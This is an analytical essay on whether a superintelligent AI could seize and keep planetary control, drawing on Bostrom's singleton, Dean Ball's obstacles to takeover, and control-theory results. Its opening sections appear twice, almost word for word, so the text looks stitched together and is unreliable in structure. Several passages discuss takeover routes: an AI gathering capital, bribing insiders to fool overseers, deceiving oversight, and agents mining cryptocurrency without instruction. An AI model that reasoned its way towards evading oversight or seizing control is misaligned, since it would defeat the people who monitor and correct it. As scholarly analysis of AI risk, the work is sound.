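# Whether an interconnected world prevents any single system from gaining lasting control of it

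## The claim, the reply and the meaning of control

People have long asked whether an empire could take and keep control of the whole world, and lately they have asked the same about artificial intelligence. Most of the recent argument concerns superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best human thinking in almost every domain. Some writers expect that such a system, if its goals conflicted with human ones, could overpower every government and company that opposed it. Others doubt this. They argue that economies, infrastructures and societies depend on one another so closely that steering one part requires understanding all the others, which no single mind could do, however intelligent.

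Part of the disagreement is about what "control" means. A system that could black out a continent for a week would have frightening power, but it might not be able to run the continent's farms for fifty years.

### What counts as control

A single system means one agent, or many copies or parts that act on one set of goals. It may be an AI, a state, or a group of people using AI. Ten thousand copies of a program are a single system if they follow one plan, but not if they serve rival firms. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has an encyclopaedia entry with a similar test, under which humanity as a whole would qualify only if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent.

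Planetary-scale control is the ability to decide the outcomes one cares about across the world and to stop others from reversing them. How much this requires depends on the outcomes. Preventing anyone from building a rival system requires watching laboratories and chip factories, while setting the diet of every household also requires steering farms, ports, shops and kitchens. Sustained control is planetary-scale control that survives shocks, rivals and changes in the controller itself for decades or longer. The controller can change when an emperor dies, a party splits or an AI system trains its successor, and whoever or whatever comes next may have different goals.

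In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom adds that a singleton need not be monolithic or meddlesome. A superintelligent machine, for example, might enforce a few background conditions so lightly that people hardly noticed it in daily life.

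His definition therefore requires a singleton to prevent a great deal but manage fairly little. He said only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop challengers from emerging. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one, mainly because human organisation has grown from bands to states to international bodies. However, he also expected that wider use of cryptography could make centralised versions harder to build.

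Power also comes in different strengths. The power to disrupt is the ability to break something, and anyone with a hammer can do that to a piano without knowing anything about music. The power to deny is the ability to withhold something from others, as a parent does by locking the lid and keeping the key. The power to direct is the ability to make something do a chosen thing. A parent who wants a child to play the piano well needs this last kind, which takes years of lessons, a fairly willing child and an ear for what is going wrong.

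So complexity mainly makes direction harder. It protects much less against destruction, and may even make it easier, since damage to one part of a closely linked network can spread to the rest. Denial falls between the two, because it can be used to get some direction. A parent who keeps the key until the child has tidied the bedroom gets a tidy bedroom without having to know where anything goes, because the child knows. This works when the parent can check the result at a glance, but much less well when only an expert could tell good work from quiet sabotage.

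### The argument in premises

The claim that an interconnected world defeats any would-be controller has roughly this form:

1. The world's domains (finance, energy, food, transport, politics and so on) depend on one another, so that a push on one moves the others.
2. Anyone who wants to steer one of them therefore needs a model that spans them all.
3. No single system can build such a model and keep it current while the world changes.
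4. So a system that tries to control the world will either fail to get control or lose it.

The first premise is the safest, although dependence is a matter of degree. A cap on the price of diesel changes what hauliers charge and what supermarkets stock, but barely affects violin makers. The second premise is much stronger, and the first is not enough to support it. Central banks set interest rates without a model of everything, in part because they can watch what happens and adjust. The second premise holds only if side effects spread between domains quickly and strongly enough to undo the steering before the controller can correct it. The third premise covers both building the model and keeping it up to date, and a system might manage one without the other.

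The conclusion also means different things for different strengths of control. If control means directing every outcome everywhere, the conclusion is almost certainly true but not very reassuring, because a system could have far less control and still decide the matters important to its goals. If control means something like Bostrom's light-handed enforcer, the second premise looks doubtful, because an enforcer has to detect threats, and it can do that without forecasting things like next year's grain harvest.

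### Ball's four obstacles

The American policy analyst Dean Ball makes the fullest recent statement of the sceptical case in his essay *2023*, published in March 2026 and named after the year in which he formed its ideas. Ball fully believes that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, and strongly suspects that they will do so within a decade. But he argues that even a hostile system facing no AI-specific safeguards would fail if it tried to take over the world.

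His reason is that intelligence, which he defines as the ability to extract patterns from data, is different from knowledge. He imagines Aristotle raising a child with an IQ of 300, or 1,000, in ancient Greece, and doubts that the child would invent modern science. Too much of science came from trying things and seeing what happened, which takes time and money no matter how intelligent the experimenter is.

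Ball then lists what a takeover would require. The system would need capital. It would have to deal with complex systems that even a superintelligence would find hard to predict, because some processes allow no shortcut to their outcome, an idea Ball takes from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. It would need knowledge that people hide or cannot write down (the economist Friedrich Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge). Ball's example is the chipmaker TSMC, where no single employee knows everything the firm knows how to do. The system would also repeatedly face procedures that include human oversight. Ball's argument depends on the combination of these obstacles. He concludes that existential risk from AI is "highly unlikely", but he still expects serious harm from malicious use of AI.

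Only two of the four obstacles, unpredictable systems and scattered knowledge, have much to do with interconnection, and these support the third premise above. The other two, the need for money and the presence of human checks, would slow a takeover in a much simpler world too. Ball's argument is therefore broader than the claim about entanglement and could hold even if that claim failed.

The appeal to combination has to account for how success or failure at one obstacle affects the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system had an even chance of getting past each of four obstacles and that success at one had no bearing on the others. It would get past all four about 6% of the time. But a system with money can pay insiders, whose knowledge helps it fool overseers. If the first success raised the chance of each of the others to 80%, the overall chance would be about 26%. Failure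 at one obstacle can also make the others harder, since one exposed theft may put every bank and laboratory on guard. Ball's conclusion depends on which of these effects is stronger, and the essay has no estimate of either.

Much also depends on where the system starts. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in September 2025, Ball argued that scenarios of overnight takeover ignore the decades needed to integrate AI into physical systems, with their cycles of investment and construction. That is a strong objection to a sudden coup by a newcomer, but it has less force once those decades have passed. Later in his 2026 essay, Ball pictures a future version of Anthropic's model Claude so embedded in American infrastructure and large organisations that life without it would be hard to imagine. A system in that position would already have access to capital, inside knowledge and many of the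 procedures that were supposed to stop it.

Ball has since focused more on that slower route. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports on a lecture he gave on 22 October 2026, when he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He criticised an assumption he sees across the industry that AI systems will come to make economic and political decisions for people, and argued that people should refuse that outcome. This is compatible with his doubts about conquest, but a warning against handing over control makes sense only if complexity alone will not prevent the handover.

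### Better than the defenders

The most common reply to Ball disputes the second premise, holding that no system will understand everything but that a takeover doesn't require it. According to *what if superintelligence is just weak*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, an AI need not be omniscient or omnipotent, only smarter and better than the humans it faces. Similarly, if two people fight in a dark room, both are nearly blind, but the one who hears slightly better still has an advantage.

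A reader who commented beneath Ball's essay made the answer more specific. Ball illustrates the limits of intelligence with the task of predicting exactly where rivers and lakes will form on a dry planet fifty years after rain arrives. The commenter points out that taking over the world does not require such foresight, and that without it humans already run an economy and build the extremely complicated machines that print advanced chips. On this view, AI would instead need to automate every economically relevant task, and Ball would have to name the tasks he thinks AI will never do. The commenter concedes that if AI systems could not do all those tasks, takeover would be unlikely, largely because they could not support themselves afterwards.

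I find this a better way to frame the dispute than talk of omniscience, but it skips a step.

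## The claim, the reply and the meaning of control

People have long asked whether an empire could take control of the whole world and keep it, and more recently whether an artificial intelligence could. Most of the recent argument concerns superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human thinking in almost every domain. Some writers expect that such a system could overpower every government and company in its way if its goals conflicted with human ones. Others doubt this, arguing that economies, infrastructures and societies depend on one another so closely that steering one part requires understanding all the others, which no single mind could do, however intelligent.

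Part of the disagreement is about what "control" means. A system that could black out a continent for a week would have frightening power, but it might not be able to run the continent's farms for fifty years.

### What counts as control

A single system means one agent, or many copies or parts that act on one set of goals. It may be an AI, a state, or a group of people using AI. Ten thousand copies of a program form a single system if they all follow one plan, but not if they serve rival firms. An encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses a similar test, under which humanity as a whole would qualify only if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent.

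Planetary-scale control is the ability to decide the outcomes one cares about across the world and to stop others from reversing them. How much this requires depends on the outcomes. Preventing anyone from building a rival system requires watching laboratories and chip factories, while setting every household's diet also requires steering farms, ports, shops and kitchens. Sustained control is planetary-scale control that survives shocks, rivals and changes in the controller itself for decades or longer. Changes in the controller are easy to overlook, but when an emperor dies, a party splits or an AI system trains its successor, the new controller may have different goals.

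The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Bostrom adds that a singleton need not be monolithic or meddlesome. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions so lightly that people hardly noticed it in daily life.

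His definition therefore requires a singleton to prevent a great deal but manage little. He said only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop challengers from emerging. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one, citing the growth of human organisation from bands to states to international bodies. But he also thought wider use of cryptography could make centralised versions harder to build.

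Power also comes in different strengths. The power to disrupt is the ability to break something, and anyone with a hammer can do that to a piano without knowing anything about music. The power to deny is the ability to withhold something from others, as a parent does by locking the piano lid and keeping the key. The power to direct is the ability to make something behave in a chosen way. A parent who wants a child to play the piano well needs this last kind, which takes years of lessons, a fairly willing child and an ear for mistakes.

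Complexity therefore mostly hinders direction. It protects much less against destruction, and may even make it easier, since damage to one part of a closely linked network can spread to the rest. Denial falls between the two, because withholding something people need can secure some direction. A parent who keeps the key until the child has tidied the bedroom gets a tidy bedroom without having to know where anything goes, because the child knows. This works when the parent can check the result at a glance, but much less well when only an expert could tell good work from quiet sabotage.

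### The argument in premises

The claim that an interconnected world defeats any would-be controller has roughly this form:

1. The world's domains (finance, energy, food, transport, politics and so on) depend on one another, so that a push on one moves the others.
2. Anyone who wants to steer one of them therefore needs a model that spans them all.
3. No single system can build such a model and keep it current while the world changes.
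4. So a system that tries to control the world will either fail to get control or lose it.

The first premise is the safest, although dependence is a matter of degree. A cap on the price of diesel changes what hauliers charge and what supermarkets stock, but it has almost no effect on violin makers. The second premise needs much more support than the first provides. Central banks set interest rates without a model of everything, partly because they can watch what happens and adjust. The second premise holds only if side effects spread between domains quickly and strongly enough to undo the steering before the controller can correct it. The third premise combines building the model with keeping it up to date, and a system might manage one without the other.

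The meaning of the conclusion also depends on how strong a form of control is in question. If control means directing every outcome everywhere, the conclusion is almost certainly true, but it offers little comfort, because a system could have far less control than that and still decide the matters it cared about. If control means something like Bostrom's light-handed enforcer, the second premise looks doubtful, because an enforcer has to spot threats and may be able to do that without forecasting things like next year's grain harvest.

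### Ball's four obstacles

The American policy analyst Dean Ball gives the fullest recent statement of the sceptical case in *2023*, an essay he published in March 2026 and named after the year in which he formed its ideas. Ball fully believes that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, and strongly suspects that they will do so within a decade. But he contends that a hostile system's attempt to take over the world would fail even if there were no AI-specific safeguards to hinder it.

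His reason is that intelligence, which he defines as the ability to extract patterns from data, is different from knowledge. He imagines Aristotle raising a baby destined for an IQ of 300, or 1,000, in ancient Greece, and doubts that the child would invent modern science. Better models of the world generally come from trying things and seeing what happens, which takes time and money however intelligent the experimenter is.

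Ball lists what a takeover would require. The system would need capital. It would have to deal with complex systems that even a superintelligence would find hard to predict, because some processes allow no shortcut to their outcome, an idea Ball takes from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. It would need knowledge that people hide or cannot write down. Ball's example is the chipmaker TSMC, where no employee knows how to do everything the firm does, which illustrates the economist Friedrich Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge. And it would keep running into procedures that include human oversight. Ball rests his case on the combination of these obstacles rather than any one of them. He concludes that existential risk from AI is "highly unlikely" rather than impossible, and he still expects serious harm from malicious use of AI.

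Only two of the four obstacles, unpredictable systems and scattered knowledge, have much to do with interconnection, and they support the third premise above. The other two, the need for money and human checks, would slow a takeover even in a much simpler world. Ball's argument is therefore broader than the claim about entanglement, and it could hold even if that claim were false.

How hard it is to get past several obstacles together depends on how success or failure at one affects the others. To use invented numbers, a system with an independent 50% chance of getting past each of four obstacles would get past all four about 6% of the time. But a system that obtained money could bribe insiders, learn from them, and use that knowledge to fool overseers. If getting past the first obstacle raised the chance at each of the others to 80%, the overall chance would be about 26%. Failure at one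 obstacle can also make the others harder, since one exposed theft may put every bank and laboratory on guard. Ball's conclusion depends on which of these effects is stronger, and he estimates neither.

A system's chance of gaining control also depends heavily on where it starts. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025, Ball argued that scenarios of overnight takeover leave out the decades needed to integrate AI into physical systems, with their cycles of investment and construction. This is a strong objection to a sudden coup by a newcomer, but it has less force once those decades have passed. Later in his 2026 essay, Ball pictures a future version of Anthropic's model Claude so embedded in American infrastructure and large organisations that life without it would be hard to imagine. A system in that position would already be inside many of the institutions that Ball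 counts on to stop it.

Ball worries more about a slower loss of control than about a coup. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports on a lecture he gave on 22 October 2026, when he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He criticised an assumption he sees across the industry that AI systems will come to make economic and political decisions for people, and argued that people should refuse that outcome. This is consistent with his doubts about conquest, but a warning against handing over control makes sense only if complexity alone will not prevent the handover.

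### Better than the defenders

One answer to Ball accepts that no system will understand everything but rejects the second premise, that a takeover requires it. According to *what if superintelligence is just weak*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, an AI only has to be smarter and better than the humans it faces, not omniscient or omnipotent. Similarly, if two people fight in a dark room, the one who hears slightly better has an edge even though both are nearly blind.

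A commenter on Ball's essay made the answer more specific. Ball illustrates the limits of intelligence with the task of predicting exactly where rivers and lakes will lie on a dry planet fifty years after rain arrives. The commenter points out that taking over the world does not require such foresight, since humans already run an economy and build the extremely complicated machines that print advanced chips without it. In the commenter's view, AI would need to be able to automate every economically relevant task, and Ball should name the tasks he thinks it will be unable to do. The commenter concedes that if AI systems could not do all those tasks, takeover would be unlikely, largely because they could not support themselves afterwards.

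That frames the dispute better than talk of omniscience does, but it skips a step. Billions of people with different aims run the economy, and none of them controls it. If AI systems replaced those people, none of the systems would control it either, unless they acted on one set of goals.

Whether a modest edge is enough depends on the kind of contest. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) sorts tasks by how much room they leave for doing better than humans. Some complex tasks may leave little room. She doubts, for example, that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. Competitive tasks leave plenty, because winning only requires beating the opponent, however badly both sides perform in absolute terms. The LessWrong reply holds only if gaining control of the world resembles a competitive task. Grace also describes how an edge might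 bring no advantage. Schemes might get only slightly more complicated before uncertainty swamps the planning, audiences might learn to resist better advertisements, and superb AI prosecutors might face equally capable AI defence lawyers.

Grace also makes a good case that a system somewhat smarter than one person is no match for an organised society, particularly one with AI tools of its own. An average person today can order drinks from across the ocean thanks to knowledge that a whole society has stored up, while a genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day for a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. But Grace doesn't think this settles the matter. She guesses that AI systems would beat humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, and that systems with the combined ability of a million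 present-day civilisations probably could take over. How much capability a system has, and how much of it goes into seizing power, then matters more than whether it is "superhuman".

A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that Ball's reasoning would equally show that humans cannot cause human extinction. The objection has some force against Ball, who was writing about survival, but less against the claim about lasting control, because destroying humanity is different from controlling it. Another participant in the thread imagines waves of engineered pathogens. An attacker could use these without knowing how to direct an economy, and whether the attacker could then run what remained is a separate question.

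### Learning the model

Other critics agree that control requires broad understanding but expect a sufficiently capable system to acquire that understanding. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* (2026), a post on a personal blog, answers Ball's obstacles in turn. On capital, it cites ROME, an agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training without instructions from its Alibaba-affiliated developers, and Truth Terminal, an agent that built up more than a million dollars in cryptocurrency by promoting a token on social media. On hidden knowledge, it lists hacking, bribery, phishing and straw companies as ways to obtain it, and notes that at least eight spies gave Soviet intelligence access to the Manhattan Project. On oversight, it predicts that a superintelligence would deceive its overseers.

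These examples are not equally strong. A million dollars would not buy a chip factory. The post responds to Ball's choice of TSMC by citing nine of the firm's engineers who took more than 1,000 photographs of confidential process diagrams in 2025. But diagrams contain only the part of TSMC's knowledge that someone has managed to write down, and the scheme was discovered.

The more interesting argument concerns connections between fields. Larry Page saw that links between web pages work like citations between academic papers, which led to Google's ranking method. No person can hold all published research in mind, but an AI system might search it methodically for such links. This bears on the third premise, because specialists lack a model that spans domains. Another example in the same post points the other way, though. The drugs behind Ozempic trace back to diabetes research on the venom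 of the Gila monster, a lizard. Joining two fields led researchers to the drugs, but the weight loss came as a complete surprise that they discovered only through observation.

The post's main thought experiment has the same problem. In it, the world is frozen while ten thousand copies of an AI, each thinking ten times faster than a person, work inside a data centre. One day of this amounts to about 274 years of thought, but the copies can't test their reasoning against new observations from the frozen world outside. Ball's point was that progress is often limited more by such tests than by thought.

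### What each side has to show

The same post relies at one point on the claim that a superintelligence would "by definition" navigate complex systems better than humanity could. Ball rightly complains about this habit of arguing by definition. If the word is defined that way, it is an open question whether anybody can build a system that fits the definition in the domains that matter for control. A similar gap appears in an exchange between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander. Pinker argues that any intelligent system can know only what observation and experiment teach it. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander responds that each generation of GPT models is plainly more intelligent than the last and that some later one will pass human intelligence. That may well be so, but it doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments. Anyone who supports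 the reply has to name the advantage they expect the system to have (speed, numbers, coordination, access) and show that it would grow faster than those defending against the system could respond.

Complexity also hampers the defenders, who have to notice that something is wrong, work out who is behind it, and agree on a response across governments and firms that do not trust one another. The sceptics therefore have to show that complexity hampers the controller more than the defenders.

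An attacker seizing power picks the time and place, while the defenders have to guard everything. Once in control, the attacker has to guard everything, and its opponents choose when and where to strike. Interconnection could therefore make control easier to seize and harder to keep. Competition might also prevent lasting control. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (2026), a recorded debate, the commentator Prakash Narayanan calls AI a multiplayer game in which markets keep any one system from dominating the future. However, his argument depends on the existence of rivals, so it would be about as strong in a world that was easy to understand.

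Both camps also have to apply the argument from complexity consistently. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* finds an irony in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want AI development halted. They argue that AI models are too complex for humans to make them behave predictably, but they also guess that a superintelligence might need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA. If complexity prevents engineers from controlling AI, it may also slow a superintelligence's progress in biology. The same reasoning can be a problem for Ball, because his human overseers would have to understand a machine that is itself very hard to predict. The two cases differ in practice, though, because engineers can copy a model, reset it and run the same test a thousand times, which neither an AI nor anyone else can do with the world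 economy.

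## What control theory demands of a controller

The premise that steering one domain requires a model of them all may hold for only some kinds of steering. Control theory, the mathematics and engineering of steering systems towards a goal, helps to work out when it holds. It replaces the demand to understand everything with quantities that one could in principle measure: how many different responses a controller has, how much it observes, how many points it can push on and how hard it has to push. The theorems are about simple mathematical systems, so how well they apply to a world of eight billion people depends on how well those systems represent it.

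### Enough responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of self-regulating machines, set out the law of requisite variety in 1956. Under this law, a controller needs enough distinct responses for the disturbances it has to counter. Variety is the number of distinct states something can be in, usually counted in bits. One bit covers two equally likely states, and each additional bit doubles the number.

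Suppose a dial with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, is meant to rest at 0. Every minute a jolt leaves it at one of the eight positions, each equally likely, which makes 3 bits of disturbance. The controller can see the dial but has only four responses (2 bits), which are to turn it back by 0, 2, 4 or 6 places. It can return the dial from 6 to 0, but from 7 the best it can do is turn it back to 1. So the dial always ends at 0 or 1, with equal probability, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains.

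No other strategy does better, because any one response moves the eight starting positions to eight different end positions. Four responses can therefore bring at most four starting positions to the same place, so there must be at least two end positions. More generally, when each response sends different disturbances to different outcomes, the uncertainty left in the outcome is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses, here 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

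Now suppose that 0 and 1 are both acceptable. The eight positions then fall into four pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), and each pair needs only one response. The same four responses now give complete control, although only the goal has changed. The statement of the law in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) requires each state of the controller X to go with only one state of the environment Y, so H(X) ≥ H(Y), where H is the information in bits needed to specify a state. It allows for cases like this one by counting environmental states that call for the same response as one state of Y.

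*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives a version of the argument from complexity in which complete control requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as its environment, counting every state of the environment that anyone could distinguish. On that reading, nothing smaller than the world could completely control it. But planetary-scale control covers only the outcomes the controller cares about. A controller that wants to stop people building a rival may need only a few kinds of response (ignore, inspect, cut off the power), although each would apply to an astronomical number of situations. The hard part would be telling which response each situation calls for.

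Satisfying the law is also necessary but not sufficient for control, because a controller with enough responses can still pick the wrong ones. The responses also have to be usable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a heater that lacks requisite variety because it can't warm a room during a blizzard. Responses can also come too late, which the same paper treats as a lack of "temporal" variety. It applies the idea to democracies, which might not count as democratic if their elections were too far apart to correct mistakes. A world government that could pass any law but took a year to pass each one would have a similar problem. An AI system might respond much faster, at least where it doesn't have to wait for people or machinery.

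### Enough information

A controller that could turn the dial by any number of places would still fail if it couldn't see where the dial was. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a limit on what each observation is worth. They compare open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system, with closed-loop control, which looks first. Their measure of success is the reduction in entropy, meaning uncertainty in bits about the system's state. The limit is

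ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_closed is the reduction a controller can achieve by looking, ΔH_open is the most it could achieve blind, and I(X;C) is the information its observations give it about the system. Each bit observed therefore removes at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the controller could have removed with its eyes shut.

Their simplest example is a system equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. Flipping it blind leaves the odds even. A controller that observes the state first gains one bit of information and can remove the one bit of uncertainty. Now suppose the controller of the dial can turn it by any number of places, but a blurred sensor shows only which of the four pairs the dial is in. The controller starts with 3 bits of uncertainty and receives 2 bits of information, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty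 remains, the same as when it had too few responses.

The blind term, ΔH_open, is easy to overlook, but a spring that pulls the dial back to 0 from any position removes all 3 bits without observation. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative because they send many starting states to fewer end states. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, they compare open-loop control to a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the state of the car.

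So a controller can use force in place of knowledge. A government that can't tell which of a thousand laboratories is dangerous can close all thousand. This simplifies the world instead of matching its complexity, and neither Ashby's law nor the Touchette-Lloyd bound prevents it. But closing the laboratories also ends whatever useful work they did. That loss harms a controller that depends on their medicines or chips, but matters little to one that needs nothing from them. This is another reason why denying others the ability to act takes less understanding than directing what they do.

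This form of the bound covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes analogous results for repeated actions on physical systems. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), later work extended the analysis to a broader class of costs. That paper also uses information measures to reduce drag in a turbulent flow along a wall. The approach is therefore useful beyond switches and dials, although a turbulent flow is very different from a society.

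Over time, the rate of observation matters as well as the amount. New disturbances keep arriving, and in chaotic systems tiny differences keep growing, so a controller has to take in corrective information at least as fast as new uncertainty appears. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* points out that if the channel is too slow, neither a better strategy nor stronger machinery will help. An AI system connected to millions of cameras and payment records could take in far more information than any ruler's office. But only information about the matter being controlled counts towards I(X;C), and a million payment records may contain nothing about a plot discussed in a kitchen.

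### Hierarchies and the size of a task

Rulers and chief executives compensate for the limits of one person's attention by adding people. Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist at the New England Complex Systems Institute, argues that this works only up to a point. In a strict hierarchy, two divisions can coordinate only through somebody above them both, so anything the whole organisation does together must go through the person at the top. If a task requires more distinct coordinated responses than that person can handle, the hierarchy fails, however many people work below.

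Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam make part of this precise with a hierarchy of seven people, in which a leader has two subordinates and each subordinate has two more. Each person's behaviour consists of three independent variables, each with complexity c (an amount of information). If everyone follows the leader completely, the group's complexity is only 3c, the same as one person's. The group can act on a larger scale than one person, but it has no more distinct behaviours to choose from.

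Scale here means the number of parts involved in a behaviour, as defined in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014). The obedient group has complexity 3c at every scale from one to seven. If each person instead follows the leader in one variable and decides the other two alone, the group has complexity 15c at scale one but only c at each larger scale. The sum over all seven scales is 21c in both cases. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that this sum stays constant as long as the individual parts keep the same range of behaviour. More local freedom for the same people therefore means less variety in their coordinated behaviour.

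They also extend Ashby's law, requiring a controller to have at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale. A controller can have enough complexity at one scale and too little at another. An army of ants may have plenty of fine-grained variety and still be unable to move a large object without coordinating. Similarly, a national government that sets all education policy will serve towns with different needs badly. International trade policy, however, would be ineffective if each city set its own.

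These arguments leave open how much whoever is at the top can handle. Bar-Yam argues that human hierarchies are limited because a person can attend to only so much. A machine might attend to far more. But a system doesn't gain variety just by running more copies of itself. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that exact replicas have the same complexity as the original, but at a larger scale. Ten thousand copies that all do the same thing can have a larger effect than one, but they have no more responses available. The copies gain variety when each acts on what it finds locally, but they then have to exchange information if their actions must fit together.

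This kind of delegation answers much of Bar-Yam's objection. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025) describes a layered organisation in which each level handles only the variety it is responsible for and can pass problems up or down. The person or program at the top never sees most disturbances. But the arrangement serves one set of goals only if the lower levels keep to those goals when nobody is watching, which is a problem for rulers with ambitious generals and perhaps for AI systems whose copies develop different goals.

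Delegation also works only to the extent that local problems stay local. If a port strike raises food prices, the higher prices bring down a government, and the country then leaves a trade agreement, the port manager cannot settle the matter alone. The interconnection claim therefore depends on a steady supply of problems that require both coordination across many domains and a different answer each time. Complexity alone is not enough, because if most cross-domain problems can be solved with a few standard responses, such as releasing the grain reserve or lending to the banks, a central controller with modest capacity could handle them.

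Bar-Yam himself gives the would-be controller some encouragement, arguing in *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) that the most important information for influencing a system concerns its largest-scale behaviour, and that mapping every cause from molecules to the globe is infeasible and mostly unnecessary. For example, one can predict the Earth's orbit while ignoring everything that happens on its surface. A flock of birds is harder to describe, because the average direction leaves out too much and a record of each bird contains too much. Bar-Yam admits that finding the right level of description is difficult in particular cases, and that other methods are necessary where the effects of interest range across scales.

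The multi-scale law can prove that a controller is inadequate, but never that it is adequate. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also expect that people will often be unable to calculate the complexity profiles exactly. Anyone who uses the law to argue that a planetary controller would be inadequate therefore has to rely on rough comparisons for a particular goal.

### Whether control needs a model

A controller with enough responses and sensors still has to connect them, and the second premise is that this takes a model. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem that would largely settle the matter if it proved the statement in its title, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of ...".

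*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that the good regulator theorem establishes only that some good regulators are models, namely the ones that are not unnecessarily complex. The theorem also requires very little of a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that, even under strong assumptions, the proof shows only that the controller has a fixed rule for choosing its actions. That rule could be to do the same thing in every state, so having one is little evidence of understanding.

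Virgo and colleagues offer a repaired theorem. They count something as a good regulator if, from some suitable starting point, it and its surroundings stay within a chosen range forever, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25°C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors respond. But these beliefs may be trivial. A paperweight regulates the position of a sheet of paper, and about the most an observer could attribute to it is a belief that the wind is no stronger than it can withstand. Like the spring on the dial, the paperweight doesn't need detailed knowledge because it exerts enough force.

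Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove something much stronger about more flexible agents. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action moves it from one state to another with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of those probabilities. Their agent can pursue goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and achieves each of them at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. They show that an outsider who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can work out every transition probability P with an error of at most

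√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof relies on forcing the agent to choose. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with some unknown probability. An experimenter offers it two goals: have the door open at most k times in a hundred presses, or have it open more than k times. The robot succeeds by achieving either one, and its first move reveals which it is trying for. A competent robot goes for the more likely goal. By varying k and finding where the robot switches, the experimenter learns roughly how often the door opens, even if the robot never wrote that number down.

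If a transition has a true probability of 50% and an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one, the formula limits the error to about 22 percentage points at a depth of 21 steps and about 7 points at 201 steps. An agent that pursues long plans with even moderate success must therefore have learned a good deal about how its environment works. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

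The theorem does not apply to some kinds of agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. Agents can also remain ignorant of rare transitions, which is a problem for a controller that hopes to last for decades, since wars and financial crises are rare. An agent with few goals also needs less knowledge. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with five states in a row and two possible moves. An agent with two particular goals can be optimal if it knows which move is more reliable, without knowing how reliable either one is.

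The original theorem also assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. Cifuentes removes both assumptions, so choosing at random does not spare an agent from learning about its world. He also shows that competence at a smaller family of goals is enough for the result to hold. The result still assumes that the environment has fixed rules and that every state can be reached from every other, which is not true of a world in which people invent things and species die out.

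These results support the second premise for the most ambitious kind of controller. A system that must improvise long plans against opponents in many domains is close to the theorem's general agent, and it needs a model of those domains. A system with a few fixed aims may need much less. The model also needn't include the inner workings of anything. As *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* recounts, Ashby and the mathematician Norbert Wiener held that a controller can learn enough by varying a system's inputs and watching its outputs, just as most drivers know what the pedals do but have little idea why.

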